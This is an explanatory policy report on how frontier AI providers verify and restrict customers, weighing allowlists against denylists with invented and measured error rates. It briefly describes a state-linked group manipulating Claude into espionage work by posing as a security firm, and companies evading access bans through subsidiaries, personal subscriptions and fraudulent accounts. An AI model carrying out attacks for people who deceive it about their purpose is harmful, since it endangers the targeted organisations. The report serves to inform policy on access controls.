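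A small mistake can lead to a lasting refusal. On OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge admitted submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical ID. OpenAI rejected it, and the organisation then couldn't apply again. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed Persona's check but couldn't get cyber access, and support staff said they had no way to find out why or to pass the case on. People post on forums when something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from these cases how common such refusals are. OpenAI has acknowledged at least one fault of its own. It corrected a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the individual members affected, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of getting their access back.

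Providers have a reason to keep the grounds for a refusal secret, because an explanation would help a misuser get past the checks next time. That reason is much weaker for an expired passport than for a suspected link to a criminal group, and a provider could tell customers that their passport has expired without revealing anything about suspected criminal links.

### When a cloud platform sells the access

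If the tester buys through Amazon Bedrock instead, AWS holds her account, but OpenAI still decides whether she gets cyber access. The participant terms also apply to Bedrock customers, who must submit the same information and get OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI also limits who can use Daybreak through an approved customer. It approves the organisation, its API keys and specific user IDs, and it bars the organisation from reselling access, building it into a product or letting clients use it. This means OpenAI doesn't have to identify end users it can't see, but it also rules out legitimate security products built on the same access. OpenAI refers companies with outside users to a separate partner programme.

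For ordinary models, customer checks depend more on the cloud company. US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips as of July 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, although the Commerce Department could make restrictions on cloud customers a condition of a chip export licence. If it did, cloud companies might have to verify how customers used the computing. For now, cloud companies that ask about purpose do so mostly because of their own policies or their contracts with model providers.

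### What the checks leave behind

By this point the tester has handed over an image of her passport, perhaps a selfie, her firm's papers and a description of its work. Anthropic sets the rules for how long its customers' verification data is kept, but Persona holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's platform when needed, such as during an appeal, and the company says it doesn't copy them or use them to train models. It may have to disclose the data in response to valid legal process. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on verification said that Persona had to delete the data within limits set by Anthropic, but neither that passage nor the current page gives a number of days. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona also derives templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. If this data is stolen,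 a customer can't replace it as she could a passport.

How much identity data a provider or its contractor must keep depends on what the check is for. Anthropic checks users' ages through another firm, Yoti, which deletes the images as soon as it has finished and passes on only whether the user is old enough. That works because the provider needs a single answer and never has to recognise the person again. To enforce its limit of one verification per person, however, OpenAI or its contractor presumably has to keep some record of every document or person it has already verified, even if it deletes the images. The old limit needed that record for 90 days, and the current one has no stated end. Any ban meant to follow a person to a new account also needs such a record, so deleting everything quickly would make a denylist easier to escape.

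Monitoring creates a different kind of record. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) said the purpose of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days was to study and counter attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy caused real problems with customers. Opponents of mandatory checks emphasize such records.

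### Nationality, ownership and the end user

After all these steps, the provider may still not know the tester's nationality, because OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a driving licence instead of a passport, and a licence generally doesn't show nationality. The provider also may not know who ultimately owns her firm. If she used an ordinary account to build a tool for clients, it might never learn who those clients were. Most customers have never shown the provider a document, so it knows even less about them.

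This made the US order against foreign nationals very hard to apply selectively. Anthropic received the order on 12 June 2026 and didn't explain in detail why it couldn't sort customers by nationality. But its identity check had started only two months earlier, for a small number of cases, and it described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

To enforce such a rule selectively, a provider has to ask every existing customer for the missing fact, verify the answers and handle the failures. If 100 million people took the check and 1% failed because of a blurry photo or an expired document, a million would need another attempt or a human reviewer. Business customers would have to do the same with their own staff and users. As the National Law Review pointed out, compliance could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that call the model through the API, and to foreign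 employees who use it only indirectly. A customer's software might use the same key to send requests on behalf of an American and a Canadian in the same minute.

Until that work is finished, the provider can be sure of obeying the order only by blocking nearly all its legitimate users. An ownership rule raises the same difficulty for companies, although there are far fewer companies to check and public registers contain some of the evidence. To prepare for another nationality order, a provider would have to collect proof of citizenship from everyone who uses its models, most of whom might never be subject to one.

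## Weighing wrongful exclusion against wrongful admission

A provider that asks everyone for proof of citizenship will lose some legitimate users, and one that doesn't ask will keep serving some people it is supposed to refuse. Allowlists and denylists each lead to both errors, in different proportions. To choose between them, a provider has to weigh the extra misusers an allowlist would stop against the extra legitimate users the provider would lose.

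### The rule of comparison

The allowlist is the better design when

(M_D − M_A) × H > (X_A − X_D) × L

- **M_D and M_A** are the numbers of misusers who get access under the denylist and the allowlist. A misuser is anyone the provider wants the control to stop, so under a rule against a rival state's companies, an accountant at one of them counts.
- **X_A and X_D** are the numbers of legitimate users who go without access under the allowlist and the denylist. They include people who never apply because they expect a refusal or don't want to hand over a passport.
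- **H** is the harm an average misuser does with access, minus the harm they would do without it. Someone who could do the same damage with an open-weight model adds nothing to H.
- **L** is what an average legitimate user loses by going without, compared with their next best option. It is small for a student who switches to another chatbot and large for a company whose product depends on the model.

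H and L have to be in the same unit, such as dollars a year. Few people would trust an estimate of H, so it helps to rearrange the rule:

H / L > (X_A − X_D) / (M_D − M_A)

The right-hand side is the number of extra legitimate users the provider loses for each extra misuser it stops by using the allowlist instead of the denylist. The provider can estimate this number by counting people, then ask whether a misuser does that many times as much harm as a lost user suffers. The rearrangement is valid only if the allowlist stops more misusers than the denylist. The rule leaves out the burdens of running each list, including reviewers' pay and the risk of storing passports.

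### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a million people want to use a model and 100 of them are misusers. The denylist includes 60 of the misusers, but half of those return under new names, because new identities are easy to get. The provider doesn't know about the other 40, so 70 misusers get in. The denylist also blocks 0.1% of legitimate users by mistake, which is about 1,000 people.

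The allowlist's application process deters 10% of legitimate users, or about 100,000 people. The provider wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, another 18,000. In total, the allowlist keeps out about 118,000 legitimate users and lets in five misusers.

The allowlist therefore stops 65 more misusers but loses about 117,000 more legitimate users, or about 1,800 for each additional misuser stopped. If going without the model costs a legitimate user $200 a year, the allowlist is worth having only if the average misuser does more than $360,000 of harm a year.

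Now suppose that only 10,000 people want the model, again including 100 misusers, and that all the rates stay the same. The allowlist still stops 65 more misusers but loses only about 1,160 more legitimate users, so the price falls to about 18. Writing the price in terms of rates shows why:

price = (legitimate users / misusers) × (extra share of legitimate users lost / extra share of misusers stopped)

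The second fraction is 0.117 / 0.65, or 0.18, regardless of the number of users. The list works as well as before, but the first fraction falls from 9,999 to 99 because misusers' share of the people who want access is a hundred times larger.

Intermediaries make the allowlist less effective. Suppose half of all blocked misusers get access through one. The denylist blocked 30, so 15 more get in, for a total of 85. The allowlist blocked 95, so 47.5 more get in, for a total of 52.5. The allowlist's advantage over the denylist falls from 65 misusers to 32.5, which doubles the number of legitimate users wrongly excluded for each additional misuser kept out.

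| Would-be users | Do blocked misusers find intermediaries? | Extra misusers stopped | Extra legitimate users lost | Price (lost users per misuser stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | No | 65 | about 117,000 | about 1,800 |
| 10,000 | No | 65 | about 1,160 | about 18 |
| 1,000,000 | Half do | 32.5 | about 117,000 | about 3,600 |
| 10,000 | Half do | 32.5 | about 1,160 | about 36 |

The same allowlist can therefore be wasteful for a general chatbot and sensible for a specialist model that writes exploits. H is probably also higher for the specialist model, which strengthens the case for the allowlist. But L may be higher too, because people who apply for a specialist tool usually need it for their work. If each excluded user of the specialist model loses $20,000 a year instead of $200, the allowlist is justified only if a misuser would do at least about $360,000 of harm, the same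 threshold as for the chatbot.

### Measured error rates of identity checks

Measured rates could replace the invented 2% for wrongful refusals. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues worked with the US General Services Administration to test five commercial products on 3,991 people, who photographed their ID and their own face with their own phones. The products wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. The figure of 1,800 in the million-user example rises to about 3,000 with the lowest of these rates and about 8,900 with the highest.

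These rates probably overstate how many people a provider would finally refuse. The participants never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't retake a bad photo, whereas Anthropic lets users try several times. If second attempts failed independently of first ones, a 10.5% failure rate would fall to 1.1%. But a worn licence or a poor camera will often fail again, so the true figure is probably between the two. The study also left out people who gave up partway through, some of them for technical reasons, and a provider would lose those people too.

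Fatima and colleagues measured only wrongful rejections. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on a US Department of Homeland Security test that measured both errors in seven products that check identity documents. The department used IDs from Maryland and California, along with fakes. Four products rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's threshold, and five accepted too many fakes. The product that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

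Suppose all 100 misusers in the example apply with fake documents and the provider checks nothing else. With the product that rejects 0.6% of genuine documents, about 14 misusers get in instead of five, but the provider refuses fewer legitimate users, so the number of legitimate users refused per misuser stopped barely changes, at about 1,860. With the product that rejects 97% of them, the ratio is more than 16,000. A bad product can thus raise the ratio ninefold without stopping many more misusers. But the calculation overstates how well both products work, since some misusers have genuine documents and would pass.

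Homeland Security had earlier recommended choosing document checks with error rates below 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Under the same assumptions, the figure for a product that only just met that standard on both error rates would be about 3,150.

Products that compare a selfie with the photo on a document did better. Ten of 16 met the department's thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But a match shows only that the applicant looks like the photo, which proves little if the document is fake.

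These errors shouldn't always count entirely against the allowlist. If a provider with a denylist uses the same check to keep refused users from returning, both designs wrongly reject the same people, and those people cancel out in X_A − X_D. The difference then depends only on the legitimate users lost through approval.

### Measured error rates of sanctions screening

Banks and payment firms compare names with sanctions lists, which are denylists, so their mistakes are some guide to the invented 0.1%. The European Commission (2022) reported that payment firms, by their own figures, were rejecting between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments in euros because of inefficient sanctions screening. It also reported that 99.8% of those rejections were wrong, which is about 500 wrong rejections for every right one.

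If a denylist for AI access wrongly blocked 9.4% of legitimate users, the allowlist in the million-user example would exclude about 370 extra legitimate users for each additional wrongful admission it prevented, down from 1,800, because the denylist would be excluding nearly as many people. At 0.4%, the figure would be about 1,750. But instant payments are an unusually hard case, because a firm has only seconds to decide and can't investigate an alert first. For ordinary transfers, which leave more time, the rate was close to zero. An AI provider can take a day to check whether an applicant is the person on the list, so a wrongful-block rate of 0.1% may be about right.

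Most false alarms come from names that look alike. Screening software typically scores the similarity of two names from 0 to 100 and raises an alert above a threshold. A provider that raises the threshold will flag fewer innocent people but miss more people who are on the list.

A better matching method can reduce both wrongful exclusions and wrongful admissions. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared large language models with conventional name-matching software. On average, the language models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best conventional method and found 11% more true matches. They took about half a second per comparison, which would be slow for payments but hardly matters when someone opens an account.

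The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Allen and Hatfield used another language model to help write many of the test cases, such as "Haven Banking Co." as a near miss for "Havin Bank Limited". Half of their 2,756 cases were true matches, but almost none are in real screening. They also took names and addresses from ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, although the US sanctions lists contain many names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

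EU lawmakers acknowledged in the Instant Payments Regulation that the large majority of flagged payments involve nobody on a sanctions list, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*. Payment firms must now report each year how many instant transfers they reject, including those rejected because of sanctions screening. According to Wolters Kluwer's *What is the Instant Payments Regulation?*, the first reports were due in April 2026.

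### What remains unmeasured for AI access

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans were about 11% of those that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans.

If Anthropic's reviewers were right, at least 42,000 bans were mistakes. The true number is probably higher, because users appealed only about 3.5% of bans. If 11% of all bans were wrong, 1.2 million were mistakes, but this is probably too high, since innocent users have more reason to appeal. If Anthropic has 200 million legitimate users, which is only a guess, it wrongly banned between 0.02% and 0.6% of them in six months. The invented 0.1% falls within that range.

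Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024, so about 4% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and nearly eight times as many in the first half of 2026. Appeals succeeded more often in 2026, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

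The number of bans is also a poor measure of the number of misusers, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms or regional restrictions as well as for dangerous use, and one misuser can hold many accounts. Anthropic says the laboratories behind the distillation campaigns did this.

Four of the rates that the comparison needs appear to be unpublished for AI access:

- the share of would-be users who are misusers
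- the share of legitimate users whom an identity check or an application form deters
- the share of legitimate applicants whom reviewers wrongly refuse
- the share of refused misusers who get in anyway, under a new name or through an intermediary.

In the example, deterrence accounts for 100,000 of the 118,000 legitimate users lost. If the allowlist deterred 1% of legitimate users instead of 10%, its figure of 1,800 would fall to about 440. A provider could partly estimate deterrence by counting the people who start an identity check but don't finish it. This would miss people who never start, and the provider couldn't tell which of the people it counted were misusers. It could estimate wrongful refusals by having a second reviewer check a random sample of refused applications, including those that weren't appealed.

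### Unequal harm

Even with accurate rates, multiplying the number of misusers by an average harm can be badly misleading. Suppose 99 of the 100 misusers each do $10,000 of harm and one does $10 million. The average is about $110,000, so stopping 65 more misusers appears to prevent about $7.1 million of harm. But the allowlist prevents only $650,000 if the most harmful misuser gets in under both designs, and more than $10 million if that misuser is among the 65.

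A well-funded group that can wait months and set up a convincing company may get past either an allowlist or a denylist, in which case the allowlist mostly stops casual misusers. But the most harmful misuser could also be someone with little money and no record, whom a denylist would admit and an allowlist reviewer might refuse. A provider would do better to estimate harm separately for each kind of misuser than to use one average.

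### Excluded defenders

Wrongly excluded users can lose time or income. Some of them also prevent harm to others, so excluding them puts those other people at risk. OpenAI argues in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its models can greatly strengthen cyber defence by helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster. If an allowlist keeps those people out, attackers may find the vulnerabilities first.

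In the million-user example, suppose 1% of the 117,000 extra people the allowlist excludes are defenders. That makes 1,170 defenders, or 18 for each extra misuser the allowlist stops. If each defender would have prevented more than an eighteenth of the harm one misuser does, the allowlist increases total harm, even if the other excluded users lose nothing.

A narrower product doesn't avoid this problem. In the 10,000-user version, the allowlist excludes only about 1,160 extra people, but if the product is a specialist cyber model, nearly all of them may be defenders, again about 18 for each misuser stopped. The small number of exclusions that made an allowlist look sensible for a dangerous capability could therefore be misleading if the people excluded would have used the capability for protection.

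Wrongly excluding a defender does less harm when the defender has alternatives. Hugging Face's responders could fall back on an open-weight model, so they lost time but kept some of the benefit. A defender who is approved after a week also loses much less than one who is never approved. OpenAI added further tiers to its Trusted Access programme so that people willing to prove they do defensive work could get more of what they need.

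Safeguards can affect a small share of overall traffic but a large share of defenders' work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expects its automated safeguards to affect only "a very small portion of traffic". If security work makes up 1% of all traffic, interrupting half of that work affects only 0.5% of the total. A provider would have to measure interruptions as a share of security work to find out how much its safeguards hinder defenders.

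### Adaptation by misusers

Misusers adapt to the rule, so rates from before it took effect may predict later rates poorly. In the example, half of the 60 misusers on the denylist returned under new names. If all 60 did, the denylist would stop no misusers and the allowlist would stop 95. The number of extra wrongful exclusions under the allowlist for each extra misuser stopped would then fall from 1,800 to about 1,230.

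Adaptation can also make the allowlist look worse. Suppose half of the 95 misusers blocked by the allowlist get access through an intermediary, but none of the 30 blocked by the denylist do. The allowlist then stops only 17.5 more misusers than the denylist, with about 6,700 additional wrongful exclusions for each.

An allowlist could help unauthorised resellers stay in business, because the legitimate users it excludes also want to get around it. A denylist that wrongly blocks 1,000 people gives a reseller few honest customers, but an allowlist that excludes 118,000 could give it enough to build a business. Misusers could then buy access from the same reseller. If so, a provider that made its application process less off-putting would lose fewer legitimate users and might also leave misusers with fewer places to buy access.

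## Denylists by country, company and owner

What a denylist lists partly determines how many legitimate users it wrongly refuses and how many misusers it misses. The broadest denylists for frontier AI name countries, companies, or owners whose subsidiaries the provider also turns away, rather than individual misusers. Most public evidence on how well these denylists work comes from attempts to keep Chinese companies and the Chinese state from using American models.

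### Countries

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where it offers access, and China is not among them. OpenAI publishes no list of the places it refuses, so any place missing from this list is unsupported. Customers who use the API in an unsupported place, or offer it to others there, may lose their accounts. Companies in Russia, North Korea and Iran can't use Anthropic's commercial services either, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*.

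Google's country restrictions vary by product. In *Is Hong Kong workspace account being discriminated for using AI?*, a post on Google's forum, Debbie_Lum complained about joining Google Workspace to use AI Studio and still being denied access. Debbie_Lum was told that AI Studio wasn't available in Hong Kong, but that the Gemini API might work through Vertex AI, part of Google's cloud platform. Google gives the same advice to anyone outside its listed regions. In March 2026, Google announced that it would open the Gemini web app to all users in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global (2026).

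Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks as the reasons for the company's exclusions. OpenAI has said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse, which suggests it doubts it could do so inside China. The reasons for restricting Hong Kong are less clear. According to a machine-written digest on Caixin Global's site, companies haven't stated their reasons publicly, and policy risk is probably a large part.

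Country denylists block access from particular places, but the US order of June 2026 restricted access to a model by citizenship. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Fortune that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. The group targeted about thirty organisations around the world and broke into a few. It got Claude to do most of the technical work, partly by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm.

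Anthropic said it banned the accounts as it found them. It didn't say who had registered them, which country they appeared to come from, whether they were personal or business accounts, or how the group paid. The operators might have lied about their location, taken over other people's accounts or bought access through an intermediary. Each method would exploit a different weakness, so a provider can't tell from this case which check to improve.

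Anthropic already excluded China, but that didn't keep the group out. Anthropic found the group through suspicious activity on the accounts. This single failure doesn't establish a failure rate, and the country rule may have turned away less determined groups without anyone hearing about them. But a state espionage group has money, patience and practice with false identities, so a country rule probably stops this kind of misuser least often. The rule works much better on people like Debbie_Lum, who was refused and asked about it on a public forum.

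### Companies

The US government keeps several denylists of companies, and they restrict different things. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List, which restricts exports. Listed parties face their own licence requirements on top of the general export rules, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and ownership. A supplier must get a licence before sending a listed party any item those requirements cover.

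These denylists work most simply for things that a supplier ships, such as chips and machines. They suit hosted models less well, because the customer receives only answers, and as of July 2026 the export rules didn't directly regulate even cloud access to chips. The government can still restrict a particular model by a specific order, as it did in June 2026.

The Pentagon's 1260H list names companies that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls it one of the clearest public signals of which Chinese companies the US views as threats. The list restricts what the Defense Department may buy, and the Atlantic Council says companies doing business with the US government must comply with it too. An AI provider with Pentagon contracts therefore has reason to read it closely, but neither rule makes it unlawful to sell AI services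 to a listed company.

A provider could adopt the 1260H list as its own denylist, but it would then be relying on the Pentagon's judgement, which at least one listed company disputes. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list and calls the designation "arbitrary and capricious", according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*.

Company lists also have a gap for subsidiaries. Historically, putting a parent company on the Entity List didn't affect its legally distinct subsidiaries unless they were listed too, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. A large company may have hundreds of subsidiaries and can register another in days, but a government has to identify each one and add it by name.

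### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had been supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies were on the 1260H list. OpenAI and Google confirmed the sales, which were legal. According to the Atlantic Council, the US government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable by 1 July, although some accounts of the story, including The Next Web's, said that US rules still blocked access to a few named models, including those two.

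OpenAI told the newspaper that it doesn't allow access from mainland China, but lets some companies with Chinese owners or headquarters use its tools in countries where it can enforce safeguards and monitor for distillation. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said. Another reason is that OpenAI wants AI shaped by democratic values to spread further than AI from authoritarian governments, according to 최's Korean report on the story, *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*.

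Google said it offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. It also conceded that geographical limits alone can't prevent distillation because sophisticated actors can get around them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

OpenAI suspended API access for Alibaba-linked users in June over suspected distillation and reported the activity to the US government. It told the Financial Times about the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Alibaba and Tencent didn't respond to the newspaper's questions, and Baidu declined to comment.

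OpenAI and Google knew who these customers were and chose to serve them, so the sales weren't a failure of their checks. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on what a provider wants to prevent. A provider worried about misuse can serve the Singapore subsidiaries, monitor them and cut off any that break the rules. Monitoring doesn't help if the worry is that American models make Chinese technology companies stronger, because lawful use does that too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has the second worry and told the Financial Times that Chinese-headquartered companies shouldn't get the most advanced models anywhere in the world.

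The suspension gives each side some support. OpenAI caught the suspected distillation, and it could presumably act against Alibaba's users as a group because it knew who they were. Anthropic refuses Alibaba, and says it had to trace about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to the company. A provider that lets a company open accounts under its own name can at least see what that company does. On the other hand, OpenAI acted after the suspected distillation had begun, and it can't take back answers it has already sent. A company with accounts under its own name may also have hidden ones.

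### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had tried to close this gap ten months earlier. In an announcement dated 4 September 2025, it barred organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from countries where it doesn't offer its products. The bar applies wherever the organisation operates, and it covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. The Decoder reported that the Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that were obtaining US technology.

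Chinese law can require a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic argues that such demands are hard to resist, regardless of what a company's staff prefer or where they work, so a subsidiary could end up building tools for the Chinese military or using Claude's answers to train a rival model. If this is right, asking an applicant about its purpose achieves little, because an official can order the company to change its purpose after the provider has approved it.

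By the same argument, the ownership rule excludes many people who have done nothing wrong. As worded, it bars a European carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, including its engineers in Europe. Under the rule of comparison, Anthropic would count those engineers as misusers, while someone who doubts that Beijing would ever use the carmaker in this way would count them as legitimate users wrongly excluded. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the ownership rule even if they agreed on how many people it refuses.

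Anthropic hasn't published that number, but an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If the loss were $200 million a year and the average customer paid $100,000, which are both guesses, the rule would turn away 2,000 companies. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China for 15 years, told the news agency AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because many of these companies had already chosen Chinese models.

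Some Chinese companies got around Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies had reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that bought it from a cloud platform. None of this reportedly broke US or Chinese law, but it breached Anthropic's terms. Anthropic responded by stepping up its detection, as Chang (2026) also reported in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*.

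These cases need different fixes. A provider that checked beneficial owners when a company applied should have had a good chance of catching Ant's Singapore entity, because its link to a well-known parent was not obscure. Ownership records would not have flagged ByteDance's engineers, because the account holder was an individual rather than a company. When a subsidiary buys through a cloud platform, the provider needs the platform to check ownership on its behalf.

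### The Affiliates Rule

The US government issued its own ownership rule the same month. The Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025 and extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties.

As of December 2026, the rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after it had applied for six weeks. On 9 November 2026, the day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

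The US agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, and the extension matches the new end date of the two countries' trade truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). A government can give up an ownership rule in a negotiation about something else, for reasons that have little to do with whether the rule works. Anthropic kept its own ownership rule throughout the suspension, though the company could drop it at any time.

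Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners and applies the 50% test again at each level of ownership. In one of Kharon's examples, listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so C is restricted. If C owns half of company D, then D is restricted too, even though A and B's combined economic stake in D is only 25%. A listed company that owns 49% of a business and appoints its whole board doesn't trigger the rule, but BIS treats this as a warning sign that calls for a closer look.

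| | Anthropic's rule | The Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owners that count | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions | Parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and some sanctions lists |
| Ownership threshold | More than 50% | 50% or more |
| Control without majority ownership | Covered, if it comes from the ownership structure | Not covered, but a warning sign |
| Companies based in the US | Covered | Exempt |
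| Status in December 2026 | In effect since September 2025 | Suspended until January 2027 |

Under an ownership rule, suppliers will also have to research their customers' owners. They can look up a name on the Entity List, but no government list will include every company that the Affiliates Rule covers. If a supplier knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, it must get a licence before going ahead, so for those customers the denylist works like an allowlist. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think this duty applies even during the suspension. BIS has also warned that dealing with a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed company would probably break the law anyway.

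The Affiliates Rule probably wouldn't have stopped the Singapore sales even if it had been in force. It doesn't cover the 1260H list, so their parents' place on that list wouldn't bring the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent under the rule. The rule also extends existing export restrictions to more companies without settling whether those restrictions apply to answers from a hosted model. The Atlantic Council suggests expanding the rule as a good start, but the expansion would have to address both points.

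### The comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council cites the history of commercial spyware to argue against country and company lists. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement to control exports of arms and technology with military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. When one country tightened its rules, spyware companies moved to another. The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the market from 1992 to 2024, calls this "jurisdiction hopping". QuaDream, an Israeli company, set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it.

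The Atlantic Council concludes from this that controls built only on lists of names and countries will always lag behind changes in corporate structure. It still supports export controls, but recommends following people as well as companies, because spyware founders and staff often reappear at new firms when their old ones attract scrutiny. Governments would track the officers and controlling owners of restricted companies, so a new company name would no longer count as a clean record. It also recommends checks on resellers, screening of outbound investment, and cooperation with allies.

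A weakness of the comparison is that the spyware companies were the sellers, while in the AI cases the buyer sets up in another country. QuaDream moved to escape a government that stood in the way of the sale. Both QuaDream and its buyer wanted the sale, and the government had to police them from outside. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't moved, and each can refuse a sale without waiting for a new law. A subsidiary's address in Singapore helps it only if the law or the provider's own rule makes the address matter, and Anthropic's rule doesn't.

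Unlike a government trying to stop spyware companies, a provider already has the power to refuse customers, but it lacks information about who is applying. The Atlantic Council's point about shifting corporate structures still applies, since a buyer can hide behind a new company just as a spyware seller can. But the provider can close an account as soon as it learns who is behind it. Acting that quickly is harder for a government, which has to build a case against a company abroad.

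The spyware comparison fits much better when providers disagree about whom to refuse. Anthropic's terms barred Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary from holding an account, but it could buy from Google, and from OpenAI until June 2026. A buyer in that position can switch providers without changing country or hiding its owner. One provider's refusal then has much the same weakness as one country's export control on spyware, and Anthropic loses the revenue to a competitor.

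## Allowlists of approved organisations

An allowlist with approval moves the burden of proof from the provider to the applicant. The US government had such a list for exports nearly two decades before it created one for an AI model.

### The Verified End-User programme

US exporters need a licence to send many kinds of chips, machines and materials to China. In 2007 the Commerce Department set up the Verified End-User programme, which vets each buyer once and lists those it approves. Any supplier can then ship a listed company the items named in its approval without a licence. This saves paperwork and waiting for buyers that order often, such as a chip factory that needs machine parts every week.

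Under section 748.15 of the Export Administration Regulations, the government considers whether the applicant does only civilian business, whether it has complied with US export rules, and whether it will let US officials inspect its sites. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments must vote unanimously to add a company but can remove one by majority vote.

Few companies joined. The Commerce Department approved the first five in October 2007, and the list for China never grew much beyond a dozen. That may be because a company that buys little restricted equipment gains almost nothing from approval and still has to allow inspections. One of the first five, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, was on the Entity List, the government's denylist, by the end of 2020.

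A company can also lose its approval without doing anything wrong. In August 2025 Commerce announced that it would revoke the approvals of Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, with 120 days' notice. It called the approvals a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but didn't accuse either company of misusing what it had bought. The factories then needed licences again.

### Project Glasswing

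In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were meant to use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

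On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing a Financial Times report, names Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the new members.

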